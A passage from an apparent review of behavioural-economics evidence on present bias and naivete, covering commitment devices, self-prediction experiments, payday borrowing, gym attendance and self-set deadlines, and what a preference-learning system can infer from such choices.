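The third group's results show whether the people who would benefit from instalments chose them. This group differs from the one with compulsory instalments only because most of its members refused them, so any difference in results must come from people who would refuse. For these people, instalments lowered the cost of borrowing by 192 pesos, or 6.8 per cent of the loan. DiTraglia and colleagues found no sign that people who chose instalments gained more than those who refused them.

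The value of flexibility does not seem to explain the refusals. The savings remained after DiTraglia and colleagues allowed for travel costs, the personal value of the jewellery and the other uses clients had for their money. The standard contract would be the better choice only for a client with an annual discount rate of more than 1,000 per cent. On average, clients thought they had a 92 per cent chance of getting their jewellery back, but 44 per cent of standard loans ended in default.

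This looks much more like naivete than resoluteness or sophistication. A resolute borrower would also refuse the instalments, but would then repay. A sophisticated borrower might refuse them to keep some flexibility, but would not be so wrong about the result. Still, the study does not show that present bias is the cause. Survey measures of present bias and overconfidence did not predict who chose the instalments. Clients may have been too optimistic about their income, which would mean they failed to foresee events in their lives rather than a change in their own preferences.

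The opposite mismatch is also possible. DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their clients with the American payday borrowers studied by Allcott and colleagues. Those borrowers predicted their future borrowing quite well and wanted an incentive to borrow less, but the incentive helped them less than they expected.

### Commitment without a contract

Many everyday arrangements that bind people carry no explicit penalty. *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues, 2025) treats medical appointments as one example. An appointment is free to make and fixes a time for something a person might otherwise put off. It is therefore close to what Bryan and colleagues call a soft commitment, which works through psychological consequences, such as the discomfort of not turning up. But people also make appointments because clinics require them or to avoid a long wait, so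 a learner that took every appointment as a sign of sophistication would count far too many people as sophisticated.

People can also end up under commitments they would not have sought. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes people who choose an organisation because its members have done well in the past. If the members did well because the organisation restricted their choices, a naive person may join and be bound without recognising their own present bias. The growth of such organisations would then show that restrictions can work, but not that the people who join foresee their own behaviour.

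### What a learner can infer from a yes or a no

A learner should give most weight to a commitment that a person pays for, has tried, and chooses again. Some of Schilbach's drivers come close to this. Accepting a free offer once is hardly evidence, because nearly half of the people who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less.

A learner can infer little from a person's refusal of a commitment device unless it also knows what the person did next, and most of these experiments were not designed to find out. They provide the least evidence about the resolute account, because resolute people and merely patient people both decline commitment, and a study of take-up can't distinguish them.

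Partial naivete fits the results better than either complete naivete or full sophistication. It explains both why people will pay to change their own behaviour and why they often choose penalties that do not work. A learner like that of Evans and colleagues cannot represent partial naivete, because it allows only for fully naive and fully sophisticated agents. If one of John's clients signed up, chose a penalty and then stopped after the first deposit, that learner would have to treat either the signing or the default as a random error.

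## How well people predict their own behaviour

Accepting a commitment device is only an indirect sign of what someone expects to do. Researchers can measure foresight more directly by asking people what they will do and then recording what they actually do. But people can forecast wrongly without being naive about present bias, so researchers need to consider other causes of wrong forecasts separately.

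### What separates β from β̂

Carrera and colleagues say the testable predictions of these models concern only how people want to behave in the future, how they expect to behave, and how they actually behave. A sophisticated person correctly predicts their own behaviour, while a completely naive person expects to behave as they want to.

Both parameters can be estimated from these answers using a simple model. Suppose δ = 1 and someone earns a wage w for each tedious task, paid weeks later, while the nth task has a disutility of kn. When they decide a week ahead how many tasks to do, β reduces the effort and the pay equally because both are in the future, so they plan to stop where kn = w. On the day, β reduces only the pay because the effort is immediate, so they stop where kn = βw. If they forecast that choice in advance, they expect to stop where kn = β̂w.

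Someone who chooses 40 tasks in advance, predicts they will do 38 and does 32 on the day has a β of 32/40 = 0.8 and a β̂ of 38/40 = 0.95. A completely naive person would have predicted 40, and a sophisticated one 32. The share of the bias that the person foresees is (1 − β̂)/(1 − β), here 0.05/0.2, or a quarter.

This method would fail for a resolute person. They would choose 40, forecast 40 and, if they treat the first choice as a plan, choose 40 again on the day. The calculation would then give a β of 1, even if they would rather have stopped at 32.

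Experimenters prefer to use unpleasant work rather than money in these tests. Someone with savings has little reason to care whether $20 arrives today or next week, so their choices between payments are weak evidence about present bias. People can't save up or borrow an hour of boring work, so their choices about when to do it are better evidence.

### An experiment with unpleasant tasks

In the central laboratory study, Augenblick and Rabin's *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), 100 participants chose how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, sometimes immediately and sometimes on later dates, over seven weeks. They also predicted their own choices about immediate work.

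Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, and Augenblick and Rabin estimate a β of 0.83. In the simple model above, the same drop would imply a β of about 0.89. The estimate is lower if extra tasks become unpleasant more steeply than that model assumes, because even a small cut then removes the most unpleasant tasks.

Participants predicted little of this drop. They understood at most 24 per cent of their present bias, which puts β̂ at 0.96 or higher. Rabin's website has a different abstract of *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, which gives a range of 9 to 18 per cent based on individual estimates. By either estimate, participants were close to completely naive.

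A forecast can affect the behaviour it predicts, which makes self-prediction hard to measure. If experimenters pay for accuracy, people can earn the bonus by making their forecast come true. Someone who foresees their own laziness might deliberately forecast doing a lot of work, so that slacking would lose them the bonus. If experimenters pay nothing, people may report what they hope to do. Fedyk (2016) notes in *Asymmetric Naïveté* that the size of the bonus made little difference to forecasts or choices in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment. The participants also foresaw little of their bias, so they had little reason to use forecasts to bind themselves.

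Augenblick and Rabin found that participants wanted to do 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they decided just after working than when they decided just before. They attribute this to projection bias, the tendency to assume that one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. The effect can be as large as that of present bias, so people who make a forecast before they are tired may overestimate how much they will work, even if they know their own present-bias parameter, β.

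### Predicting oneself and predicting others

Fedyk ran a similar experiment over four weeks, but asked some participants to predict other people's choices. Participants watched characters appear on a screen and pressed a key at every asterisk, in one-minute rounds that paid between 10 and 30 cents. They chose about 30 rounds per session when they decided in advance and about 26.5 when they had to start at once. Participants anticipated almost none of this drop in their own choices, but those who predicted other people's choices expected a drop of about 1.4 rounds.

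The version of Fedyk's *Asymmetric Naïveté* published in 2025 estimates a β of 0.82. Participants behaved as if they thought their own β was 1.03 and other people's was 0.87. They therefore foresaw none of their own bias but about 72 per cent of other people's (0.13 of the 0.18 by which β falls short of 1).

In January, Fedyk surveyed a class of 57 accounting students who each had to choose a company to analyse and email the choice to the instructor by April 2. On average, they expected to do this 22 days before the deadline and expected their classmates to do it 9 days before. The true average was 7 days, and about a quarter of the students were late.

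These people knew that others put things off but didn't expect to do so themselves. A friend may therefore predict someone's behaviour more accurately than that person would.

Of the 364 people who agreed to take part in the laboratory experiment, 198 finished. The people who dropped out may have been those who most overestimated how much work they would tolerate. If so, the estimates understate naivete.

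The random draw that decided which of a participant's choices took effect may also have caused error. Reddinger (2025) points out that only an immediate outcome can be certain, so a preference for certainty will look like a preference for the present. Risk may also reduce the appeal of an immediate reward more than that of a delayed one. If so, an experiment in which each choice has only a small chance of taking effect could make present bias look weaker than it is in ordinary life.

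### Gym visits

The best-known field evidence comes from American health clubs. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, found that members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month. Each visit cost them more than $17, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. This suggests they expected to go more often, though a sophisticated member might also prefer the flat fee because it makes each extra visit free. Members were also slow to cancel contracts they no longer used, which is better evidence of naivete.

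Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited 120 students and staff at Berkeley who did not go to the gym regularly and asked them directly to predict their visits in each of five later weeks. For four of those weeks, the question involved a coupon that would pay between $1 and $7 per visit, and participants also said how much money they would accept instead of the coupon. Someone who values a coupon paying $2 per visit at $6 seems to expect about three visits, so these answers served as a second forecast, which was close to the first.

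Participants predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many gym visits as they made. Acland and Levy asked again after a month in which half the participants could earn $100 for going eight times. Predictions for the same five weeks were still two to four times too high. The ratios are so large partly because the participants rarely went to the gym. Nearly half had not been once in the 37 weeks before the experiment, so they had little experience to base a forecast on.

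In an earlier version of the paper, Acland and Levy (2013) estimated that participants were two-thirds naive, meaning they foresaw a third of their bias. They could not estimate β itself from the data, but if it had a typical value of 0.7, β̂ would be 0.9. The model behind this estimate also included a gym habit that the $100 offer had supposedly created. According to *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”*, Acland and Levy misreported the statistics for this habit, and the correct ones do not confirm that it existed. This criticism makes the two-thirds figure less secure, though it does not concern the gap between predicted and actual visits.

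The gym members in Carrera and colleagues' study had more experience, but they still foresaw only about 36 per cent of their bias. Fuller information about their past visits, with an explicit warning, raised the share from 30 to 49 per cent.

### Payday loans and phone use

Forecasts are much more accurate among people who take out payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the next payday. Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, surveyed 1,205 borrowers at 41 shops in Indiana and then checked a state-wide loan database. On average, borrowers thought they had a 70 per cent chance of borrowing again within eight weeks, and 74 per cent of the control group did so.

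Borrowers' accuracy depended mostly on their experience. Those who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while those who had taken more were right on average. Learning may not explain the whole gap, because frequent borrowers may differ from occasional ones in other ways. However, in Allcott and colleagues' model, sophisticated people borrow again less often, which by itself would make frequent borrowers less accurate, the opposite of what they found.

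This study had no advance choice to compare with the later one, so the forecasts gave only the ratio of β to β̂. To find β̂, Allcott and colleagues offered borrowers $100 if they took no payday loan for eight weeks, and asked what guaranteed payment they would value equally. On average, borrowers thought the offer would reduce their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. By their own estimates, they therefore had a 30 per cent chance of collecting the $100 if they behaved as usual, and a 50 per cent chance if they responded to the offer. Someone content with their own future choices would value the offer at about $40, midway between the expected payouts of $30 and $50, because each loan they gave up would also be a loss to them.

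Borrowers valued it at $52, $12 more than the midpoint, so they seem to have been willing to pay for help in borrowing less. The $12 probably understates this, since they disliked risk and valued an even chance of $100 at only $42. The resulting estimates are 0.76 to 0.87 for β̂ and 0.74 to 0.83 for β, which means these borrowers foresaw roughly three quarters to nine tenths of their bias.

Before releasing the results, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 specialists in payday lending and behavioural economics to guess them. The specialists were told that about 70 per cent of borrowers would borrow again, and on average they guessed that borrowers would predict 40 per cent. A designer who relied on expert opinion to set β̂ would have modelled these borrowers as far more naive than they were.

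The forecasting errors of a thousand borrowers nearly cancel out, but individual borrowers can still be wrong. When asked about their past expectations, 36 per cent said they had borrowed more often than they expected and 25 per cent said less often. A value learner that observes one borrower therefore cannot assume that this person's forecast is accurate.

People also partly foresee their own phone use. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found that people substantially reduced their use of social media when they could set limits on their future screen time, which suggests that they knew they had a problem. But they were partly unaware of it, and gave too little attention to how their current use would strengthen the habit. In the paper's model, fitted to these results, self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use, so a learner that took all use as a sign of what people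 want would be wrong about that share.

### Other reasons for a wrong forecast

People also miss their own deadlines because of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks have overrun before. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, they expected to take about 34 days but took about 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

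A thesis can be late because the writing took more hours than the student expected or because the student put in fewer hours than they planned. Only the second is a sign of naivete about present bias. A value learner cannot infer from the finishing date alone whether the student disliked the work more than they had expected or misjudged its length.

Motivation affects these forecasts too. *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2016) cites experiments in which rewards for finishing quickly made people's forecasts more optimistic, while rewards for accurate forecasts made them less so. If rewarding accuracy improves forecasts, part of the error was probably wishful thinking. Fedyk found no such improvement, but the bonuses were only 10 to 40 cents, so this is weak evidence that the participants sincerely believed their forecasts.

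Asking people how many tasks they will do, instead of when they will finish, removes much, but perhaps not all, of the planning fallacy. Someone who thinks a task takes three minutes when it takes five will overestimate how many they will want to do. *Choice Misprediction*, a registered plan for a follow-up to Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, varies the length of the sentences participants transcribe. Participants predict both how long the sentences will be and how much work they will choose, so the researchers can separate mistakes about sentence length from mistakes about how much work participants will choose at a given length.

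Optimism about free time may explain some of the error in the Berkeley gym forecasts. Over the month between the two sets of forecasts, participants lowered their predictions by about two-thirds of a visit a week. The late forecasts were still lower when Acland and Levy compared early and late forecasts that both looked five weeks ahead, so the drop was not just because the weeks were closer. They suggest that people begin a term too optimistic about their schedules. In Fedyk's experiment, participants who thought themselves less biased than others also tended to expect more free time and more enjoyment of the task. Some of the estimated excess of β̂ over β in these models may therefore come from people overestimating their free time.

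People may also forget. Le Yaouanq's definition of naivete covers any lapse that people fail to foresee, so the experiment could use forgotten logins. For the same reason, a naive result on this test does not show that a person has present bias.

Finally, some people may not think ahead well enough to make a good forecast. Chakraborty and Kendall (2022), in *Noisy Foresight*, gave participants an investment problem in which the only future actions they had to predict were their own. Participants started with a dollar and chose how much to leave in an uncertain project, knowing they would decide again once they saw how it had performed (University of Miami, *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, 2026). They made substantial mistakes, although the problem involved no unpleasant work to put off. Errors of this kind need not be optimistic, whereas a naive person's always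 are. A learner could therefore check whether someone's forecasts always err in the same direction before raising β̂.

### Accurate forecasts from people who misunderstand themselves

Heidhues and colleagues suspect that the experienced payday borrowers show only apparent sophistication, and understand themselves less well than their forecasts suggest. An economist who tested the consumer in their earlier example, who had a β of 0.7 and a β̂ of 0.9, would find no gap between forecast and behaviour and conclude that β and β̂ were both 0.9.

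The two accounts differ in which parameter changes as people gain experience. If people learn the truth about their bias, β̂ falls towards β. Under apparent sophistication, β̂ stays the same and the measured β rises towards it. Heidhues and colleagues argue that the payday results look more like the second pattern.

Borrowers also overestimated the effect of the $100 offer. They expected it to lower their chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points, but the actual drop was only about 4. Experienced borrowers predicted this no better than inexperienced ones. People who overestimate how much weight they will give to the future would be expected to make this mistake when offered a new incentive.

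Allcott and colleagues favour the explanation that many borrowers forgot about the offer. People collected only 44 per cent of the $100 gift cards they had earned, compared with 76 per cent of the $10 cards for taking part in the survey, which they received the day after. Borrowers may also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The payday data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test would use a change that people could not forget, such as a permanent price rise.

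Heidhues and colleagues describe several changes that should expose the misunderstanding. A smoker with a stressful job may correctly predict that they will keep smoking until the stress eases, but wrongly predict that they will then quit. If the smoker learns that cigarettes are more harmful than they thought, they cut back less than they expect to. They explain this by concluding that they must benefit from smoking more than they had realised, which can undo the effect of the news.

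The theory also predicts correlations between beliefs that don't support each other. For example, the most naive smokers should be the most likely to think both that smoking helps them socialise and that the alternatives are just as dangerous. Researchers could look for this correlation without measuring anyone's β.

Occasionally a false self-image produces good behaviour. Suppose someone repeatedly divides work between now and later, and tends to put it off. Because they think they are patient, they take their delays as evidence that they are usually very busy. An average day then seems quieter than usual, so they do a reasonable amount of work. Heidhues and colleagues show that such a person can end up acting exactly like someone without present bias who has learned how busy they really are. A value learner that observed consistent choices and accurate forecasts would have no evidence of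 the bias until the person's circumstances changed.

### How the error varies with domain and experience

The share of their own bias that people foresee varies widely from one setting to another:

| Study | Setting | β | β̂ | Share of own bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedyk | Unfamiliar screen task | 0.82 | 1.03 | none |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Transcription tasks | 0.83 | 0.96 or more | 24% or less |
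| Acland and Levy | Gym, people who rarely went | 0.7 (assumed) | 0.9 | about 33% |
| Carrera and colleagues | Gym members | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Allcott and colleagues | Payday loans | 0.74–0.83 | 0.76–0.87 | about 76–92% |

The estimates of β̂ come from different methods, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the payday borrowers and everyone else is too large to dismiss. Allcott and colleagues suggest that borrowers forecast well because their mistakes are expensive and obvious, and because they face the same decision every few weeks. Gym members also get many chances to learn, but they lose little by missing a visit. Laboratory participants have little at stake and little practice.

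Practice with a particular decision seems to matter more for accurate prediction than how much is at stake. The pawnshop clients in Mexico City stood to lose their jewellery but were still far too confident of getting it back. The payday borrowers with few recent loans faced the same high charges as the other borrowers, but their forecasts were much worse.

Practice also doesn't reliably help people predict their behaviour under new conditions. The experienced borrowers forecast their usual behaviour well but their response to a new incentive badly. The newcomers to the Berkeley gym greatly overestimated how often they would go, but judged fairly well how many extra visits a coupon would bring.

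A value learner should therefore not assume a single β̂ for each person. For an unfamiliar choice, it should start by assuming that the person is close to completely naive. If the person has made the choice many times and the consequences were clear, it can expect their forecast of their own behaviour to be roughly right, but it should become less certain again as soon as the price, the incentive or the surroundings change.

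## Procrastination and deadlines

A value learner will often know when someone did a task but not when they had meant to do it. Doing a task late fits the naive account, in which people put tasks off while intending to do them soon, but it also fits other accounts, including some in which preferences never reverse.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a task is unpleasant, pays off later and loses some of its value with each day of delay, while its cost stays the same. A patient person without present bias does it at once if it is worth doing. For people with present bias, the predictions differ:

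| | No deadline | Final deadline | Would accept a penalty for missing an earlier date | Evidence against the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | may delay forever | may wait until the last day | no | people set themselves costly deadlines |
| Partially naive | may delay forever | may wait until the last day | perhaps, but may choose the wrong date | self-set deadlines work as well as any others |
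| Sophisticated | delays for a limited time | delays for a limited time | yes, if delay does enough harm | self-set deadlines make people worse off |
| Resolute | keeps to the planned date | keeps to the planned date | no | people miss planned dates without learning anything new |

These predictions become harder to tell apart when the task is easier to do on some days than others. Someone with no present bias may wait for a free afternoon, and may never do an optional task if no afternoon is free enough.

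Early deadlines are also less attractive when the effort a task takes varies from day to day, just as commitment was in Laibson's example. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a task that brings no extra benefit if done sooner and takes an amount of effort drawn afresh each day from the same distribution. They prove that even a sophisticated person would want the latest possible deadline, because more days mean more chances that the task will be easy on one of them.

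### Do people set themselves useful deadlines?

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reports the best-known experiments. In one of them, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each had to write three short papers. One section of the course had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines at the start and lost 1 per cent of a paper's grade for each day it was late.

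These students had good reasons to choose the last day as the deadline for every paper. They would get no feedback before the end of the course, and they could still hand papers in early. Yet only 27 per cent chose the last day for all three. On average, the students set their deadlines 42, 26 and 10 days before the end.

The class section with imposed deadlines had an average grade of 88.8, against 85.7 for the section whose students chose their own. Students who chose evenly spaced deadlines did almost as well as the section with imposed deadlines, so Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that the others had spaced their deadlines badly. But students who spread out their work may have been better organised. Ariely and Wertenbroch also assigned whole sections to the two conditions, so the sections may have differed in other ways.

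Their second experiment assigned 60 people individually to one of three deadline conditions. Participants had three weeks to proofread three meaningless texts, each containing 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day a text was late. Those with weekly deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who chose their own deadlines, then those with only a final deadline.

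Ariely and Wertenbroch suggested that people know they procrastinate but do not choose the best deadlines to prevent it. They called this "partial naiveté", but left open whether people misjudge themselves, struggle to work out good deadlines, or deliberately keep some flexibility.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people and did not reproduce its result. As in the original, most of those who could set themselves deadlines did so, on average about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But the three groups did not differ detectably in errors found, days late or earnings. Many participants never submitted some or all of the texts, and even the group with weekly deadlines submitted only 52 per cent of them. The replication appeared in July 2026 in *Psychological Science*, which had also published the original.

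Ariely no longer had the original instructions, so Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct them for their replication. They also moved the work online, doubled the payments and penalties, and capped the total penalty so that nobody could lose money. These changes applied to all three groups, so they do not obviously explain why the deadlines made no difference. An almost identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier gave virtually the same results.

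The data also contain patterns one would expect from careful work. People who reported spending more time on a text found more errors, and those who found many errors in one text found many in the others. The sample was large enough to detect differences as big as the original ones, though it could have missed small ones. Hyndman and Bisin also point out that the original earnings do not match the stated payment rule, under which many participants should have lost money.

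The same two economists, Bisin and Hyndman, had already tested deadlines with a different task in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2014, final version published in 2020). They asked students in New York to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 random strings of characters. Students had to finish each list in one sitting of at most two hours, and earned nothing for a list finished after its deadline. In one version, 81 students had a week to do a single list for $20. In the other, 197 students had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each.

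About a third of students who could set an earlier deadline for the single list set one. In the three-list version, between 33 and 62 per cent set one for the first list, depending on the session. Students who could set deadlines completed 37 per cent of the three lists, compared with 41 per cent for those with evenly spaced deadlines and 47 per cent for those with only a final deadline. The gap between 37 and 47 per cent was statistically significant. With a single list, students who could set a deadline did somewhat better than those who could not, but the difference could be due to chance.

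Deadlines made students start earlier, but also closer to the deadline they faced, which left less time to recover from a failed attempt. Students who began a few hours before a deadline finished the list less than half the time, while those who began at least a week before finished at least 70 per cent of the time.

Bisin and Hyndman tested whether some students wanted deadlines only as reminders. In an extra session, they let some students request daily email reminders. If deadlines were only substitutes for reminders, these students should have been less likely to set them, but 31 out of 39 did, compared with 6 out of 16 students who could not get reminders.

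| Experiment | People | Set themselves early deadlines | Effect of deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, short papers | 99 | 73% set at least one | higher grades with imposed deadlines than with self-set ones |
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, proofreading | 60 | on average, spread out their deadlines | best results with imposed deadlines, then self-set ones |
| Bisin and Hyndman, three lists | 197 | 33–62% for the first list | fewest lists finished by those who could set deadlines |
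| Hyndman and Bisin, proofreading | 124 | about 90% for each text | none detected |

The evidence therefore still supports the finding that people set themselves deadlines, but not the finding that deadlines improve their work. This also weakens the evidence that people space their deadlines badly, because Ariely and Wertenbroch judged the spacing by comparing it with evenly spaced deadlines. If evenly spaced deadlines do not help, choosing a different spacing is not a mistake. Nobody has repeated the classroom study, so its result still stands, with the weaknesses already mentioned.

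Another experiment suggests that intermediate deadlines can do harm. Hyndman and Bisin describe how Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) offered students $95 to spend 75 hours studying in a particular room over five weeks. More than 60 per cent of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40 per cent of those who also had weekly targets.

### Giving up because the task is hard

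On average, students in the single-list experiment put their chance of finishing at between 86 and 91 per cent, but only 46 to 57 per cent finished. A naive person would make this kind of error, because they would expect to start a task that they later put off.

However, 77 to 87 per cent of these students did try. They predicted almost correctly whether they would attempt the list but were badly wrong about whether they would succeed. Only 41 of their 104 attempts produced a correct list, and many students gave up after a failure. Most of the gap between forecast and result therefore seems to come from students misjudging the task.

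The three-list version is harder to interpret. Students estimated their chance of finishing all three lists at 83 to 90 per cent but attempted only 53 to 61 per cent of the lists. They had to do the lists in order, so someone who got stuck on the first could not start the second until the first deadline had passed.

Bisin and Hyndman also estimated β by fitting a model to the times at which students finished. With a single list, the estimate for the students they classed as present-biased was 0.23, an extreme bias. When they used the time of the first attempt instead, the estimate rose to 0.62. A learner that used only completion times would therefore have attributed to impatience much of the delay caused by the task's difficulty.

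For students with three lists, the estimate of β was 1.00, meaning no present bias. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repeating a task leads people to plan for it, which helps them control themselves. If so, this would lend some support to the resolute account, although many of these students also set themselves binding deadlines, which a resolute person would not need. Bisin and Hyndman conclude that the students underestimated their own self-control, whereas naive people overestimate theirs.

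This difference between one list and three may result from the model's assumptions. For the single list, Bisin and Hyndman let the cost of students' time follow a different pattern for present-biased students than for the rest. For three lists, they assumed the same pattern for everyone because the calculation was otherwise too demanding. They also did not record students' plans, so they could not check whether students who finished had followed one.

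### Late work without time inconsistency

Many psychology courses require students to take part in a set number of hours of research. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, tracked students' progress through these hours from start to finish, not just the day they finished. Students who discounted future rewards more steeply tended to procrastinate more.

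Discounting can lead to delay even without preference reversals. Suppose the student receives the credit at the end of term no matter when they do the hours. If they discount exponentially with a γ of 0.99 per day, they give an hour of work ninety days away about 40 per cent of the weight of an hour today. On the first day of term they will plan to leave the work until late, and they will carry out that plan without changing their mind. If long sessions are tiring, they will spread the hours out but still do more of them near the end.

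A hyperbolic discounter may also work late, but may have meant to start earlier. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask students at the start of term when they intended to do their hours.

Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, also studied students' research hours. As their title suggests, delaying can sometimes be a person's best choice. In their project description, *Procrastination as temporal decision making*, they treat starting, continuing and finishing a task as separate decisions, any of which a person can put off. They also simulate delays caused by discounting and by the inconsistency that non-exponential discounting produces. The Max Planck Society's *The science of procrastination* lists other causes from Chebolu's work, including waiting for the right conditions, misjudging how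 long a task will take, and protecting one's self-image from possible failure.

Uncertainty about the time available may also cause procrastination. *The Timing of Suboptimality* studies people who can divide their time between a task that pays off immediately and one that pays off later. They come close to the best strategy when they know how much time they have. The paper attributes procrastination to the difficulty of dividing time when the end date is uncertain.

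Recent studies of school and university students give little help in choosing between the three accounts. In *Reducing Procrastination on Programming Assignments via Optional Early Feedback*, Gao and Sakhnini (2025) added two early deadlines to each three-week assignment in a university computing course. Students earned no marks for meeting these deadlines, but they got extra test results that would not be available later. Between 44 and 53 per cent of students started in the first two weeks, compared with 13 to 23 per cent in the previous semester, when there were no early deadlines.

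A present-biased student might respond this way because the feedback comes soon after the work. But a student without present bias also has a reason to start before useful feedback disappears. The study compared two semesters, so the students may also have differed in other ways. Average grades did not differ significantly, so the later starts in the first semester did not clearly harm students' results.

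*Cross-Subject Predictive Validity for Learning Outcomes of Delayed Start Behavior* (Gutterman, Gurung and colleagues, 2026) examined delays of minutes instead of weeks. It measured how long 711 seventh-grade pupils took to begin online maths practice after the first pupil in their class had started. Pupils with longer average delays later scored slightly lower in both maths and English, even after accounting for earlier scores. The delay may therefore reflect something general about a pupil, such as poor self-regulation. But the study did not record when pupils meant to start, so it cannot show whether they foresaw the delay.

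### Why completion times cannot reveal present bias

Heidhues and Strack show that a rush of activity before a deadline does not establish present bias, even under conditions that favour the researcher. Some economists have used such a rush as evidence of it. In Heidhues and Strack's model, a person has a fixed number of days to do a task once. The payoff from doing it varies from day to day, with each day's payoff drawn independently from the same distribution. The researcher knows the exact probability that the person does the task on each day, but not the distribution of payoffs.

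In this model, someone who has not yet done the task becomes more likely to do it, or at least no less likely, as the deadline approaches. With many days left, it makes sense to wait for an easier one. As the days run out, the person has fewer chances of finding one and so settles for a harder day. This is true with or without present bias, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated, so a last-minute rush is compatible with every type of agent in the model.

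Heidhues and Strack prove that if the probability of completing a task, given that it isn't already done, never falls as the deadline approaches, then a sophisticated agent with any present-bias parameter β could have produced that pattern, given a suitable distribution of payoffs. With minor restrictions, the same holds for a completely naive agent. A value learner therefore can't learn anything about β from completion times without making assumptions about the payoffs.

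A two-day example shows why. Suppose a task must be done today or tomorrow, and δ is 1. One person has no present bias, and their cost each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. They expect a cost of 20 tomorrow, so they do the task today if it costs less than 20, which happens half the time. Another person has a β of 0.5, and their cost each day is equally likely to be 5 or 35. They also expect a cost of 20 tomorrow but count it as 10, so they do the task today only if it costs 5. That also happens half the time, so we can't tell the two people apart by their completion times, however many we observe.

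Observing people over more days does not solve the problem of telling present bias apart from differences in the cost of acting. Heidhues and Strack compare two people who have thirty days to pay a parking fine, one without present bias and one sophisticated person with a β of 0.8. If the two draw their costs of paying from slightly different distributions, their chances of paying differ by at most half a percentage point on any day. If either has not paid by the last day, the chance of paying then is about 73 per cent.

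Researchers usually deal with this by assuming a particular shape for the distribution, but the choice of shape can determine the result. In another example, Heidhues and Strack start with a person who has no present bias and whose payoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere within a range. They assume the researcher knows the true average and spread of the payoffs, but not the shape of the distribution. If the researcher assumes a normal distribution, the estimated β is about 0.82. With an extreme value distribution, another standard choice, it is about 0.56. Both models fit the data closely, so the researcher could not tell from the fit that the person has no present bias.

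As Heidhues and Strack note, Slemrod and colleagues (1997) observed that random changes in how busy people are can explain why they file their tax returns on different dates. Martinez and colleagues (2017) estimated present bias (β) from filing dates, but had to assume a shape for the distribution of payoffs. Bisin and Hyndman's estimates of β likewise depend on an assumption about how the value of students' time changes from day to day.

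The result is limited in that it lets the researcher choose any distribution of payoffs, including ones that would be implausible for a particular task. Under the model, a single person's probability of doing the task can't fall as the deadline approaches, although the probability can fall in a group that mixes different kinds of people. If payoffs can follow a different distribution each day, the model can easily explain a fall even for a single person, for any β.

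Heidhues and Strack find that present bias is easier to identify if the researcher knows how much a person would pay, on each day, to keep the option of doing the task later. As the chances of an easy day run out, this amount should fall quickly for a person without present bias and more slowly for a present-biased person. But even this information may not be enough to determine the present-bias parameter β. In one example with five days of data and no long-run discounting, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits. With twenty days, the data determine β closely if the researcher already knows the long-run discount factor δ.

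### Does procrastination favour the naive account?

Procrastination fits the naive account, but completion dates alone cannot distinguish that account from other explanations. People may well put off their tax returns because they wrongly expect to do them tomorrow, but they may also be waiting for a free evening or have planned from the start to file late.

The deadline experiments provide some evidence against complete naivete, because many people accepted deadlines that could lose them money or marks. They were offered the choice once, so some may have accepted without much thought, as people did with the gym contracts. The poor results of self-set deadlines in the three-list experiment count against full sophistication, though the students may have misjudged the task rather than themselves.

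All of these experiments had a final deadline, so they did not test whether people would put off a worthwhile task forever, which is where naive and sophisticated agents differ most.

Studies that recorded when people expected to act provide better evidence for naivete. In Fedyk's survey, accounting students acted much later than they had expected to, though optimism about free time could explain part of this gap. A learner given only the fact that someone filed a tax return on the last day should barely change its estimate of β, and has no grounds to conclude that the person did not care about filing.

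## Whether people keep to their plans

Studies of commitment devices, forecasts and deadlines rarely identify anyone as resolute. A few economists have tried to find resolute people by fitting all three accounts to each participant's choices and counting how many participants each account fits best. Their experiments involve risk or unknown probabilities instead of delay, so they test whether people keep to plans in general, but not whether people resist the temptation of immediate rewards.

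### Planning to gamble

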